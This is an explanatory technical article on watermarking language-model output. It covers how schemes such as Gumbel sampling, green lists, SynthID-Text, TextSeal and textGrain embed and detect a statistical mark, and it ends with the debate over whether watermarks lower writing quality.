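Christ, Gunn and Zamir set a stricter goal in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Nobody without the key should be able to distinguish watermarked text from ordinary output by any practical computation, even after sending the model many prompts of their choice. Aaronson credits them with improving his scheme to reach "true cryptographic indistinguishability".

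In their method, the program starts by drawing tokens with ordinary random numbers and tracks how surprising its choices have been, measured as the sum of −log₂ *p* over the tokens printed. When the total is high enough, the block of text is so unlikely that the model will almost certainly never write it again. The program then uses the whole block, with the key, to compute the random numbers for the next part, so those numbers are also very unlikely to recur.

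The weather choice has about 1.49 bits of entropy, so a block with 128 bits, a common target in cryptography, would need about 86 choices like it. Text with few real choices would take much longer to reach that total, and a short answer might end before the mark begins. Long blocks also make the mark fragile because, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note, replacing any token in a block destroys the signal in the next one. Christ, Gunn and Zamir gave proofs and ran no experiments. The companies whose watermarks this section describes have chosen weaker guarantees and short contexts, which let the marks survive more editing.

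### Same prompt, same answer

Even with a perfect guarantee for one text, the plain Gumbel scheme gives the same answer whenever a user asks the same question, because the key and the text so far fix every choice. Chatbot users would quickly notice that a button for trying again did nothing. In the earlier example of twenty open choices, one key would always select the same answer from about 3.5 billion possibilities.

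Masking within each answer doesn't solve this, because the program starts a new list of contexts for each one. Dathathri and colleagues describe a version that keeps the list across several answers, which extends the guarantee to all of them. But the more answers the list covers, the more often the program has to leave a token unmarked.

The other remedies mix some true randomness back in. When the key fully determines each token, the evidence is strongest but the output has no variety. Adding randomness increases variety and weakens the evidence, which disappears once tokens no longer depend on the key. The designs differ in how much randomness they add.

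TextSeal, which Meta published in May 2026, uses two keys. For each token, the program picks one key at random and applies the Gumbel rule with it. A setting called α is the probability of using the second key, so at 0 the scheme is plain Gumbel and at 0.5 it uses both keys equally often. At 0.5, with two equally likely words, two runs agree at a given point 75% of the time, whereas with a single key they always agree. The program can also switch keys when a context repeats, so it needs ordinary random numbers only from the third occurrence on.

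Meta's own researchers, Sander and colleagues, later found that using two keys makes the watermark harder to detect. The checker can't tell which key produced a token, so it has to compute a score with both and average them. At an α of 0.5, this halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of √2, and a text has to be about twice as long to compensate.

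Their new version, TextSeal2, appeared in October 2026 and borrows a different way of mixing from *AutoMark*. Instead of choosing between keys, the program blends every keyed number with a fresh random one:

new *r* = Φ(ρ × Φ⁻¹(*r*) + √(1 − ρ²) × η)

Φ⁻¹ converts a number between 0 and 1 into a value on the bell curve, η is a new random value from the same curve, and Φ converts the blend back. The setting ρ runs from 0, which gives ordinary sampling, to 1, which gives the plain Gumbel scheme. If the keyed number for "overcast" is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9, an η of 1 makes the new number 0.88, and an η of −1 makes it 0.63. With 0.63, "grey" would be chosen if the other two numbers stayed at 0.6 and 0.3. The blended numbers are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the proof for the Gumbel scheme applies unchanged.

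TextSeal2 also keeps two keys, but it merges their numbers into one before blending. It adds the two bell-curve values and divides the sum by √2, which gives another value from the same bell curve. A checker with both keys can recompute the merged number exactly. The method works with any number of keys, with no loss for a checker who holds them all.

In December 2026, the French company Mistral described a different method in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The program has several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one for each request. A repeated prompt therefore usually gets a different keyring and a different answer, while every token within an answer still follows the Gumbel rule in full. Mistral tried up to 64 keyrings and also offers AutoMark's blending as an option. It checked the proofs of its guarantees by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

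### What OpenAI has disclosed of textGrain

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company said textGrain puts a statistical signal into word choices and adds no special characters. The company also planned to release the technology as open source and to add details to its technical report in the following weeks.

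textGrain limits how much randomness the key can use up. Li Xiang, the technical report's first author, gave a simplified example in an interview for Fan Xiaoli's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), an article in *China Science Daily*. A model gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. With half of the keys, the probability of "warm" becomes 70%, and with the other half it becomes 30%, so it still averages 50%. Both words remain possible with any key. An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88, so the key uses up 12% of the entropy in this example.

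Two outside papers set out the actual rule. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give the formulas, and Sander and colleagues describe the steps in words:

1. The key and the recent tokens divide the vocabulary into a number of blocks and fill a table with random scores. The table has a row for each block and a column for each of several possible versions of the draw.
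2. The program distributes each block's probability over the columns. It gives more to cells with high scores, but every column must receive the same total, and the dependence between block and column must stay within the entropy budget, written β.
3. The key selects a column. The program draws a block from that column with fresh random numbers, and then a token from the block according to the model's probabilities.

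The weather example can show this in a table with two blocks and two columns. One block contains "grey" and the other contains "overcast" and "cloudy", so each block has a probability of 0.5. Without a watermark, each of the four cells would hold 0.25. If the scores favour "grey" in the left column and the other block in the right, and the budget allows a shift of 0.1 per cell, the favoured cells rise to 0.35 and the others fall to 0.15.

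| | grey | overcast | cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column selected | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Right column selected | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Because each column is equally likely, the model's probabilities are unchanged on average. "Overcast" and "cloudy" stay in a three-to-two ratio throughout, since the key acts only on blocks. The key uses 0.12 of the 1.49 bits here, or about 8%.

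Step 2 is an optimal transport problem, a type of calculation developed for moving goods at the lowest cost. The calculation needs the model's probabilities, so the program can't do it in advance and has to repeat it for every token. Sander and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their own implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 in a minimal one.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that when only a small share of a long text still carries the mark, for example after heavy editing, there are cases in which a test can find the Gumbel mark but no test can find textGrain's. They attribute this difference to the limited number of columns. Saving some randomness doesn't cause it by itself, because they also constructed a simple scheme that uses up the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in such a case. Their result applies as texts grow without limit, so it doesn't show how large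 the difference is for an ordinary essay.

### When a smaller model drafts the text

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This creates a problem for any watermark that replaces the random draw, because some tokens come from a different draw.

Suppose the small model gives "grey" a probability of 0.7, "overcast" 0.2 and "cloudy" 0.1, while the large model gives them the usual 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The small model proposes "grey" too often, so the program accepts it with probability 0.5/0.7. It always accepts the other two. The program therefore rejects 20% of proposals. After a rejection, it chooses evenly between "overcast" and "cloudy", the words the small model proposes too rarely. In total, "grey" appears with probability 0.5, "overcast" with 0.2 + 0.1 and "cloudy" with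 0.1 + 0.1, which are exactly the large model's probabilities.

The program can mark the drafts with the Gumbel rule, but it can't simply reuse the same keyed numbers to choose a replacement. Because "grey" won the first draw, the other words' numbers are likely to be low, so they are no longer a fair sample. Replacements made up about a third of the text in Sander and colleagues' experiments. The first TextSeal uses its second key for replacements, which splits the signal between two keys.

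TextSeal2 instead uses the time each losing token still needed when the race ended. With the *r* values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, "grey" wins the draft race after 0.73 units of time, when "overcast" still needs 0.08 units and "cloudy" needs 1.13. These remaining times are fresh random numbers, but a checker can still partly predict them from the keyed numbers. The program runs one more race with the remaining times from all the drafted positions to decide how many drafted tokens to keep and which token comes next. The output follows the large model's probabilities exactly, and the program accepts as many drafted tokens as it would without a watermark.

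Sander and colleagues compared the schemes on 200-token answers from the open model Qwen3.5-9B, setting every scheme to the same level of variety. Their detector would wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand.

| Scheme | Detected, ordinary sampling | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
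| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With ordinary sampling, four of the five schemes differ by too little to rank, given margins of error of two to four points. The large differences appear under speculative decoding, where the other schemes had to mark the last token of each round with an unrelated key. OpenAI's own method for textGrain raised its figure to 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

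Meta was testing its own scheme in this comparison, and the ranking may depend on the test. In Mistral's experiments two months later, on 256-token answers, Keyrings did better than TextSeal2, textGrain and SynthID-Text when the schemes were matched for loss of variety.

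## Testing a text for the mark

A watermark detector runs a hypothesis test. It starts by assuming that the text came from a source without the key (the null hypothesis). The detector uses the key to compute a score for the text, then calculates the probability that unmarked text would score at least that high. If this probability, called the p-value, is below a limit the operator set in advance, the detector reports a mark.

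A low score doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Goldwasser's notes give human authorship as the null hypothesis, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues define it more exactly as text written without knowledge of the red-list rule, which includes the output of any model that uses a different key or none. A low score also doesn't show that the text is unmarked, because marked text can score no higher than unmarked text when the model had few plausible words to choose from. For this reason, Lattimore's detector returns either "watermarked" or "unknown".

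### Why the prompt can be missing

Each token's keyed number depends only on the key, the token itself and the few tokens before it, so the checker needs neither the prompt nor the model. In unmarked text the numbers are spread evenly whatever the subject, so the checker knows what distribution to expect by chance. The checker can also test an excerpt that lacks the start of the answer. If the context is four tokens long, it can score every token in the excerpt except the first four.

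Detection is less reliable without the prompt, because the checker doesn't have the model's probabilities and can't tell which words were open choices and which were forced. The forced words are counted in the total with the rest, adding noise but no signal.

### Counting green tokens

For a green-list scheme, the checker recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *N* the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary, the score is:

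*z* = (*N* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the excess over the count expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count under chance, so *z* is the excess measured in standard deviations.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the checker finds 128, *z* is 28/7.07, or about 4. On the bell curve, an unmarked text has about 1 chance in 27,000 of scoring that high. The exact calculation, the same as for at least 128 heads in 200 coin flips, gives about 1 in 22,000.

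Most marked texts score much higher. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment with a bonus of 2, the average text had 159.5 green tokens out of 200, which is a *z* of 8.4. One continuation of an article about the Bee Gees reached 12.7, or roughly 190 green tokens. But a list of ice hockey results and times scored only 2.4, and a sports story that the model recited from memory scored −1.1.

The bell curve is inaccurate for very small probabilities in short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with a passage that has 28 green tokens, when a quarter of the vocabulary is green and about 9 would be expected by chance. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. An exact binomial calculation for 36 tokens gives about 5 in 100 billion, hundreds of times larger. Either figure is strong evidence of a watermark, but a detector that reports tiny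 p-values should use the exact calculation.

### Adding up the Gumbel scores

To test for Aaronson's mark, the checker recomputes the keyed number *r* of every token and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). An *r* of 0.5 contributes 0.69, one of 0.92 contributes 2.53, and one of 0.99 contributes 4.61. OpenAI's textGrain detector uses the same kind of sum, which Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee identify as Fisher's method, a classic way to combine p-values. Each token's p-value is 1 − *r*, the chance that an unmarked token would have a number at least as high.

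In unmarked text, a token's score has a mean and variance of 1. The total for *T* tokens is therefore about *T*, with a standard deviation of √*T*.

In marked text, a printed token with probability *p* has an average score equal to the harmonic number of 1/*p*. The harmonic number of a whole number *n* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*. For example, when two words are equally likely, the program prints the one with the higher *r*, so the printed word's score is the higher of two random scores. These scores behave like the times at which randomly set timers ring, with an average wait of one minute. If two timers start together, the first rings after half a minute on average, and the second takes another minute on average. The higher score therefore averages 1.5, which is the harmonic number of 2.

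| Probability of the printed token | 1/*p* | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.92 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.28 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.19 |

A formula that uses Euler's constant, about 0.577, extends the harmonic numbers to fractional values such as 3.33. The rows for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to "grey", "overcast" and "cloudy" in the weather example. Their values average 1.78 when weighted by how often the model picks each word.

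In a watermarked text of 200 tokens, each an even choice between two words, the total score averages 300. Without the watermark it would average 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1. The watermarked average is about 7 standard deviations higher, too far to reasonably attribute to chance.

In real text, the context often leaves only one plausible next word. Suppose that in a 200-token text, only 40 tokens are even choices between two options and the rest are fully determined. Each of the 40 adds an average of half a point, so the total averages 220, only 1.4 standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance. About one unmarked text in 12 would score as high.

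A longer text gives a stronger result, but the gain is slow. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text and the noise grows with the square root of the length, so four times as much text only doubles the result. With a fifth of the tokens open, the average result reaches 4 standard deviations at about 1,600 tokens.

| Tokens that are even choices | Average result at 200 tokens | Length for an average result of 4 |
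|---|---|---|
| All | 7.1 | 64 tokens |
| Half | 3.5 | 256 tokens |
| One in 5 | 1.4 | 1,600 tokens |
| One in 10 | 0.7 | 6,400 tokens |
| One in 20 | 0.35 | 25,600 tokens |

At these lengths, the average marked text reaches 4, so about half of marked texts would still fall short. To catch nine in ten when one token in five is open, the checker would need about 2,800 tokens.

An unmarked text is also more likely to score 4 or higher here than in the green-list test, because the Gumbel total has a longer upper tail than the bell curve. At 200 tokens, it has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of scoring at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1 in 32,000 on the bell curve. *TextSeal* avoids this problem by calculating the p-value from the sum's exact distribution, the gamma distribution.

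### Facts, proofreading and temperature zero

Anthropic lists several kinds of text on which its test works badly, and the arithmetic above explains all of them. The simplest is a short passage, because 16 tokens give an average result of only 2 even when every token is an even choice.

A model has few words to choose from when it states a fact. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Such a word adds nothing to the expected excess. A general rule in *TextSeal* implies that each bit of entropy adds at least 0.447 to that excess. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy and adds 0.5.

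When Claude is asked to fix only the grammar and punctuation of a text, the result carries little of the mark. Claude writes out the whole corrected text, but it is almost certain of every word it copies. Suppose it makes 20 corrections in a text of 500 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely words. They add 10 points to the score, against a standard deviation of 22, so the test would not detect the mark. The mark is easier to detect in a translation, because Claude chooses every word.

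At temperature zero, the Gumbel scheme and SynthID-Text leave no mark because there is no random draw for them to replace. A green-list scheme can still work, because the program adds the bonus before it picks the highest-scoring token, and the bonus can change which token that is. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested it with beam search, which makes no random draw either. With eight beams, half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, they detected 99.2% of texts, slightly more than with sampling. With a bonus of 1, they detected 87.3% with beam search and 76.7% with sampling. Beam search can look ahead for phrases that contain many green tokens and that the model also rates highly.

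### How much signal code can carry

Aaronson thought that most code has plenty of entropy. The reader who had raised the question replied that, in their experience, models copy the conventions of the code around them, and most projects run a formatter that removes every choice about spacing and brackets. Names and comments remain, but names are often short. The reader doubted that these would provide enough entropy and asked whether anyone had done experiments.

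Such an experiment would have to measure the share of tokens that are free choices. Aaronson is right that a long program contains many of them, but the forced tokens in between add noise, so the number of free choices alone doesn't determine the test result. Forty even choices give a result of 1.4 in 200 tokens but only 0.5 in 1,600. The share probably varies a great deal between a commented script in a new project and a small change to a strictly formatted one. If one token in 20 is an even choice, the average result reaches 4 only after 25,600 tokens, which is more than 2,500 lines at ten tokens a line.

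### Giving forced words less weight

A checker who knew which tokens were forced could leave them out and score only the even choices. An average result of 4 requires only 64 even choices, so if one token in five is an even choice, 320 tokens would be enough instead of 1,600. If one in 20 is, the length needed would fall from 25,600 tokens to 1,280. More generally, according to Lattimore, when a share β of the tokens are even choices, the length needed grows roughly as 1/β² for a checker who scores every token, but as 1/β for one who can pick out the even choices.

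The checker can't know exactly how open the choice of each token was, but a language model can estimate it from the text. *TextSeal* runs a second model over the passage and gives each token a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on this estimate. The weighting doesn't by itself cause false positives, because the weights depend on the text and not on the key.

Meta's researchers measured how much weighting helps on text from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Without weights, the median marked text had a p-value of about 1 in 63,000. When a compressed model of 0.8 billion parameters supplied the weights, the median was about 1 in 1.6 million, and with the full 27-billion-parameter model it was about 1 in 160 million. The small model needed 1.4 gigabytes of memory and the large one 50. A provider can get a good part of the benefit with the small model, but its detector then needs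 a model to run.

### Better tests for weak marks

In 2026 Lattimore, of Google DeepMind, published a test for the Gumbel mark that is better in theory than Aaronson's sum. The advantage comes in text where the model is nearly sure at every step but occasionally prints an unlikely word. Such a word can be chosen only if its *r* is very close to 1. In Aaronson's sum, a printed word with a probability of 1% scores 5.2 on average, compared with 1 for an unmarked word. Lattimore instead uses 1/√(1 − *r*), which averages nearly 18 for the 1% word and 2 for an unmarked one, and caps it so that no single word can decide the result. If the unlikely option has the same small probability at every step, the length of text needed grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of that probability, rather than to the square of the inverse.

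The new test doesn't help when most tokens are completely forced and a few are even choices, because the required length still grows as 1/β². Lattimore also proved a lower bound for steps drawn independently from the same distribution. It implies that no test that ignores the model can do much better in that case, whatever distortion-free watermark the provider uses. In Lattimore's brief trials on real language, the new test did slightly worse than the old one. So far, providers have no reason to give up the simple sum for the new test, although a checker could run both for a small statistical penalty.

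Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found that when textGrain uses a fixed number of columns, which is OpenAI's default, the simple sum detects the mark in long texts whenever any test can. More complex tests can't improve on this because textGrain leaves a weaker signal than the Gumbel scheme, particularly where the model is nearly certain. They also proved that the sum doesn't reduce missed detections as quickly as possible as a text gets longer, and they propose a test that does.

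Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), sought a mark that nobody can notice without the key, in the strict sense of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, and that survives changes to many separate words. Earlier schemes with both properties assumed that a fixed share of the tokens had entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is 15.6 bits, compared with one bit for an even choice between two words.

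Mazor and colleagues need only one bit of entropy in a fixed share of the tokens, however large the vocabulary. Their program hides a codeword from an error-correcting code in the text, and the detector tries to recover that codeword instead of adding up scores. A forced word that doesn't fit the codeword is treated as an error for the code to correct. They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the mark survives random replacement of up to almost half the tokens. The proof shows that low entropy per token doesn't in itself prevent watermarking, but it applies only to sufficiently long stretches of text, so it doesn't guarantee a usable mark in a 200-token function.

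### Scoring SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text gives every token a value of 0 or 1 in each layer of the tournament. The simplest score is the mean of these values, which is close to 0.5 in text without the watermark. With 200 tokens and 30 layers there are 6,000 values, so the standard deviation of that mean is about 0.0065.

Earlier layers contribute more than later ones. For an even choice between two words, the printed word's mark averages 0.625 in the first layer, 0.609 in the second and 0.597 in the third. When the two words' marks differ, a layer favours one word over the other, so the next layer has a less even choice.

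Dathathri and colleagues therefore also use a weighted mean, in which early layers count for more. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) gives one set of weights, which fall in equal steps from 10 to 1 and are then rescaled to average 1. With 30 layers, the first layer has a weight of 1.82 and the last has a weight of 0.18.

Studies disagree about how much the weighting helps. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* reports that the weights raise the detection rate at the same false positive rate. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) found the weighted and plain scores nearly equal, especially at high temperatures, and left the weighted one out of its tests. In *WorldCup Sampling*, which adapts the tournament to carry a hidden message, the weighted mean did better in one setting and the plain mean in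 another.

These findings may be compatible. Weights from 10 to 1 increase the noise by about 11%, so they help only if they increase the signal by more than that. At a high temperature the next word is less predictable, so the later layers still add plenty of signal, and giving them less weight helps less.

SynthID-Text also has a Bayesian detector, which estimates the probability that a text is marked. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes how the detector combines evidence across tokens and layers, allowing for cases where both candidates in a match were the same word. Developers must train it on marked and unmarked examples. Meta's researchers chose not to use it in *TextSeal* because its estimates depend on the training texts and it has no guaranteed false positive rate. They were comparing a rival's method with their own, but the objection is sound. A provider could partly answer it by running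 the detector on a large collection of unmarked text and using the results to set a detection threshold, though that threshold might produce a different false positive rate on other kinds of writing. Anthropic's announcement gives no scoring rule for Claude's version.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false positives, but the checker then needs more text or misses more marks. The next table is based on the bell curve and the same assumption that one token in five is an even choice.

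| False positive rate | Threshold (standard deviations) | Length for an average text to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 540 tokens |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 950 tokens |
| 1 in 32,000 | 4 | 1,600 tokens |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 2,260 tokens |

Making false positives 10,000 times rarer takes only about four times as much text. If the length of the text is fixed, though, a higher threshold misses more watermarked texts, especially when the mark is weak. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the threshold from 4 to 5, false positives fell in theory from about 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 million. The detection rate fell only from 98.4% to 97.8% with a bonus of 2, but from 76.7% to 50.4% with a bonus of 1.

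The right threshold depends on how many texts the operator will test and how serious a mistake would be. A university that runs 10,000 unmarked essays through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate should expect about 100 false alarms. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, it would most likely have none. OpenAI aims for 1% with textGrain, and Rijo reports that at this rate its detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages.

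A theoretical false positive rate needs checking against real writing, and the rarer the errors, the more text this takes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used about 500 texts per setting, far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000. Meta's researchers ran their detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The share of false positives stayed at or below the theoretical rate, and matched it closely down to about 1 in 10,000. Even a million passages provide little evidence about a rate of one in a million, since the expected number of errors is one.

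### Repeated phrases

The test treats each token as independent evidence, but a repeated phrase has the same keyed numbers every time. Suppose a person writes a 200-token product description that repeats a brand name 20 times, and under the provider's key the second word of the name happens to have an *r* of 0.98, a number that high occurring for one word in 50. Each use scores 3.9 instead of 1, so the name alone raises the total by 58 points, or about 4 standard deviations, and makes the unmarked text look marked.

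To correct for repetition, a detector can count each combination of context and token only once. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' example, if "Obama" is green after "Barack", the detector counts it the first time and leaves later repeats out of both the green count and the total number of tokens. *TextSeal* does the same, while OpenAI's detector for textGrain scores only the first occurrence of each context.

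Skipping repeats can also make the detector more sensitive. The model usually had little choice of words in a repeated phrase, so the phrase mostly adds noise. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using a longer context as an additional safeguard.

Removing repeats within a text doesn't make different texts independent of each other. If thousands of contracts contain the same long clause, its words have the same numbers in all of them, and a detector that tests the clause alone will flag every copy or none. The false positive rate is an average over possible keys, but a provider has only one key or a few.

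### Testing with many keys

Testing a text against more keys raises the chance of a false alarm. If a checker tests an unmarked text against ten keys, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that none of them matches is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Roughly 10% of unmarked texts would therefore match at least one key.

Checkers will often have to test a text against several keys, because each provider has its own and some will have more than one. One of Aaronson's readers suggested changing the key from time to time, so that a match would also show roughly when the model wrote the text. Another, Alex Selby, noted that checking whether a text came from any AI at all would mean trying a very long list of schemes and keys, which weakens the evidence from each.

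The usual correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of keys. To keep the total at 1% with ten keys, the checker sets the error rate for each test at 0.1%, and the length needed in the table above rises from 540 to 950 tokens. With 1,000 keys, the rate for each test falls to 1 in 100,000, which takes about 1,820 tokens. The required length grows slowly as keys are added, and Selby did not consider this the main difficulty. Getting every developer to use a watermark and share a way to test for it would be much harder.

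Mixing keys within a text can make the mark much harder to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered picking one of several keys at random for each token, to make the green lists harder to discover. The checker wouldn't know which key applied, so it would have to count a token as green if it was green under any of them. With five keys and a quarter of the vocabulary green under each, 76% of the tokens in unmarked text would count as green, which leaves little room for marked text to have a higher share. They suggest changing the key only every 100 to 200 tokens.

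Searching a longer document for a marked passage also involves a series of tests. *TextSeal* divides the document into overlapping windows of different lengths, about 960 of them for 12,000 tokens, and adjusts the p-value for the number of windows it tries. Meta's researchers placed 400 marked tokens in longer and longer Wikipedia texts. A single test of the whole document failed to reach the 1% level beyond about 4,000 tokens, but the window search still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens, with an adjusted p-value below 1 in 10,000.

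## Checking that marked text is no worse

Anthropic's help page states that Claude's watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. Gruber took this literally and first guessed that the mark would consist of invisible characters, which would leave the words unchanged. When Anthropic explained that the mark lay in the choice of words, he argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, on Daring Fireball, that any such mark must make the writing worse.

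### Gruber's argument

Gruber claims that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" say roughly the same thing, but a writer has reasons to prefer one. Gruber wants a language model to find the most precise word every time.

He accepts that a tool must trade quality against speed and cost, because the user gains from all three, but objects that a watermark serves somebody else. He calls it offensive that anything but the user's needs should influence the text, and points out that Claude will mark even an answer that nobody else will read.

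Gruber argues that a detectable watermark makes text worse by definition. If the key changes which word the program prints, it must sometimes make a worse word more likely and the model's best word less likely. He thinks the only open question is how much worse the text gets. He allows one exception, for cases where the model's own scores are wrong about which word is best.

Gruber's last point is that counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't reveal a subtle loss of quality. Google illustrates its watermark with the sentence "My favorite tropical fruits are mango and…", and says that "bananas" would score higher than "airplanes". Any reader would notice "airplanes", but Gruber worries about getting "bananas" where "pineapple" would have fitted better. Readers wouldn't give a response a thumbs-down for that word choice.

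Anthropic says that code carries less of the mark because it often has to be exact. In his follow-up post, Gruber argued that good prose has to be just as exact. He said that damage to prose goes unnoticed because readers can still make sense of sloppy writing, whereas sloppy code fails to run. He called it possible but highly unlikely that a watermark leaves quality intact, and said the companies would show examples if it did.

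### The replies

Aaronson replied bluntly that Gruber doesn't understand how language models sample. The program would have drawn the word at random anyway, and a user can't tell a draw computed with a key from any other. One of Aaronson's readers added that the key is as likely to push the choice toward the most probable word as away from it, but Gruber considered only the cases where it pushes away.

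Daniel Jalkut, a friend of Gruber's, replied in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that there is no "one true token". The model treats all the candidates as acceptable, so favouring one over another is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. By that reasoning, a green list with an enormous bonus would be acceptable too, but it does harm the text. Jalkut's comparison with a random number generator is more careful. Reversing the digits of every number would leave the generator's output as random as before, but replacing every odd number with 1 and every even number with 2 would not. A watermark is harmless in this sense only if, like reversing the digits, it leaves the output as random as before.

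Alex Meiburg, commenting under Aaronson's post, showed how a watermark can do that. His argument uses whole sentences instead of tokens, and begins with a program that nobody could object to:

1. Two copies of the model each draft the next sentence, and the program always keeps the first draft. The second copy makes no difference.
2. The program flips a coin to choose between the drafts. Both come from the same model, so the text is still as good as before.
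3. When one draft has an even number of words and the other an odd number, heads now means "keep the even one" and tails means "keep the odd one". Each still wins half the time.
4. A rule replaces that coin. After an odd sentence the program keeps the odd draft, and after an even sentence the even one.
5. A secret rule replaces the odd-and-even rule. It depends on so many details of the previous sentence that its decisions look random.

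The signal appears at step 4. Suppose that half of all drafts have an odd number of words. In ordinary text, a sentence then matches the one before it half the time. Under the rule, a match fails only when neither draft matches, which happens a quarter of the time. A text of 100 sentences would have about 75 matches instead of 50, which is five standard deviations above chance. Yet the model wrote every sentence in it as an ordinary draft. When the question is the title of Tolstoy's most famous book, both drafts are "War and Peace", so the rule has no effect.

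Step 5 addresses the possibility that the odd answers to some question are worse than the even ones, in which case the simple rule would always pick the worse kind. It uses a rule that changes which kind it picks whenever the previous sentence changes at all, so its picks have no lasting connection to quality. This is one layer of SynthID-Text's tournament, with sentences as the candidates.

### What Gruber gets right and wrong

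Gruber described Claude's watermark as a green list, and his reasoning is sound for green lists. They lower the probability of likely words on average, which makes the text worse unless the model's scores are a poor guide to quality, an exception Gruber allows for.

With a distortion-free scheme, the key sometimes displaces the better word, as Gruber says, but he is wrong that this must make the text worse. If every complete answer keeps its original probability, averaged over keys, then the average score of an answer stays the same under any method of scoring, including Gruber's own taste. Comparing one marked answer with one unmarked answer can't show whether the watermark lowers quality, because two unmarked answers to the same prompt also differ, and either one may be better.

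The comparison with code has a similar answer, because a watermark can hardly affect a word that the model is sure of. When the model is undecided between "grey" and "overcast", ordinary sampling also chooses at random. A user who dislikes the result needs a model with better judgement, which removing the watermark wouldn't provide. Gruber objects that ordinary randomness is meant to improve the text, while the watermark's randomness has another purpose. But the text depends on the probabilities with which words are drawn, whatever the purpose of the draw.

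None of this answers Gruber's objection on principle. He writes that he would object even if the prose lost nothing, because the provider applies the mark behind the user's back and keeps the means of checking it. One of Aaronson's readers replied that AI companies already shape their models for many ends besides the user's, from the selection of training data to the screening of answers. That is true, but it shows only that the practice is common. Meiburg's two drafts also give Gruber an argument, because Meiburg grants that a good writer, asked to choose, might pick the second. A tool that chose between drafts on quality would serve the user better than one that chose in order to embed a signal, although ordinary sampling doesn't choose on quality either.

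Real output is worth testing despite the mathematical guarantee, because the guarantee is an average over keys and a provider uses only one or a few. The guarantee also holds only if the software does what the paper describes.

### Google's test on live traffic

Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million Gemini responses, some unmarked and some marked with the distortion-free version of SynthID-Text, according to a passage quoted by Daring Fireball. Among the ratings that users left, the share of thumbs-up was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the share of thumbs-down was 0.02% lower, both well within the 95% confidence intervals. Because the two shares add up to 100%, these differences are a single measurement, apart from rounding.

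The smallest harm the test could detect depends on the number of ratings, but the passage gives only the number of responses, and most people never rate a response. The next table shows the margin of error for a few possible numbers of ratings, assuming two groups of equal size and about as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down.

| Responses that got a rating | Ratings | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 million | ±0.04 points |
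| 1 in 100 | 200,000 | ±0.4 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | ±1.4 points |

If 1% of responses were rated, the test would probably have detected a watermark that changed 1% of ratings from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, but it could easily have missed one that changed only 0.2%.

Gruber has a point on a separate issue, the sensitivity of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More responses reduce the random error, but they don't make each rating more sensitive to quality. Each user saw one answer and had no alternative to compare it with. If the watermark had put a slightly worse word in every answer and no user had changed a rating because of it, the ratings would not have shown the loss in quality, even across 20 billion responses.

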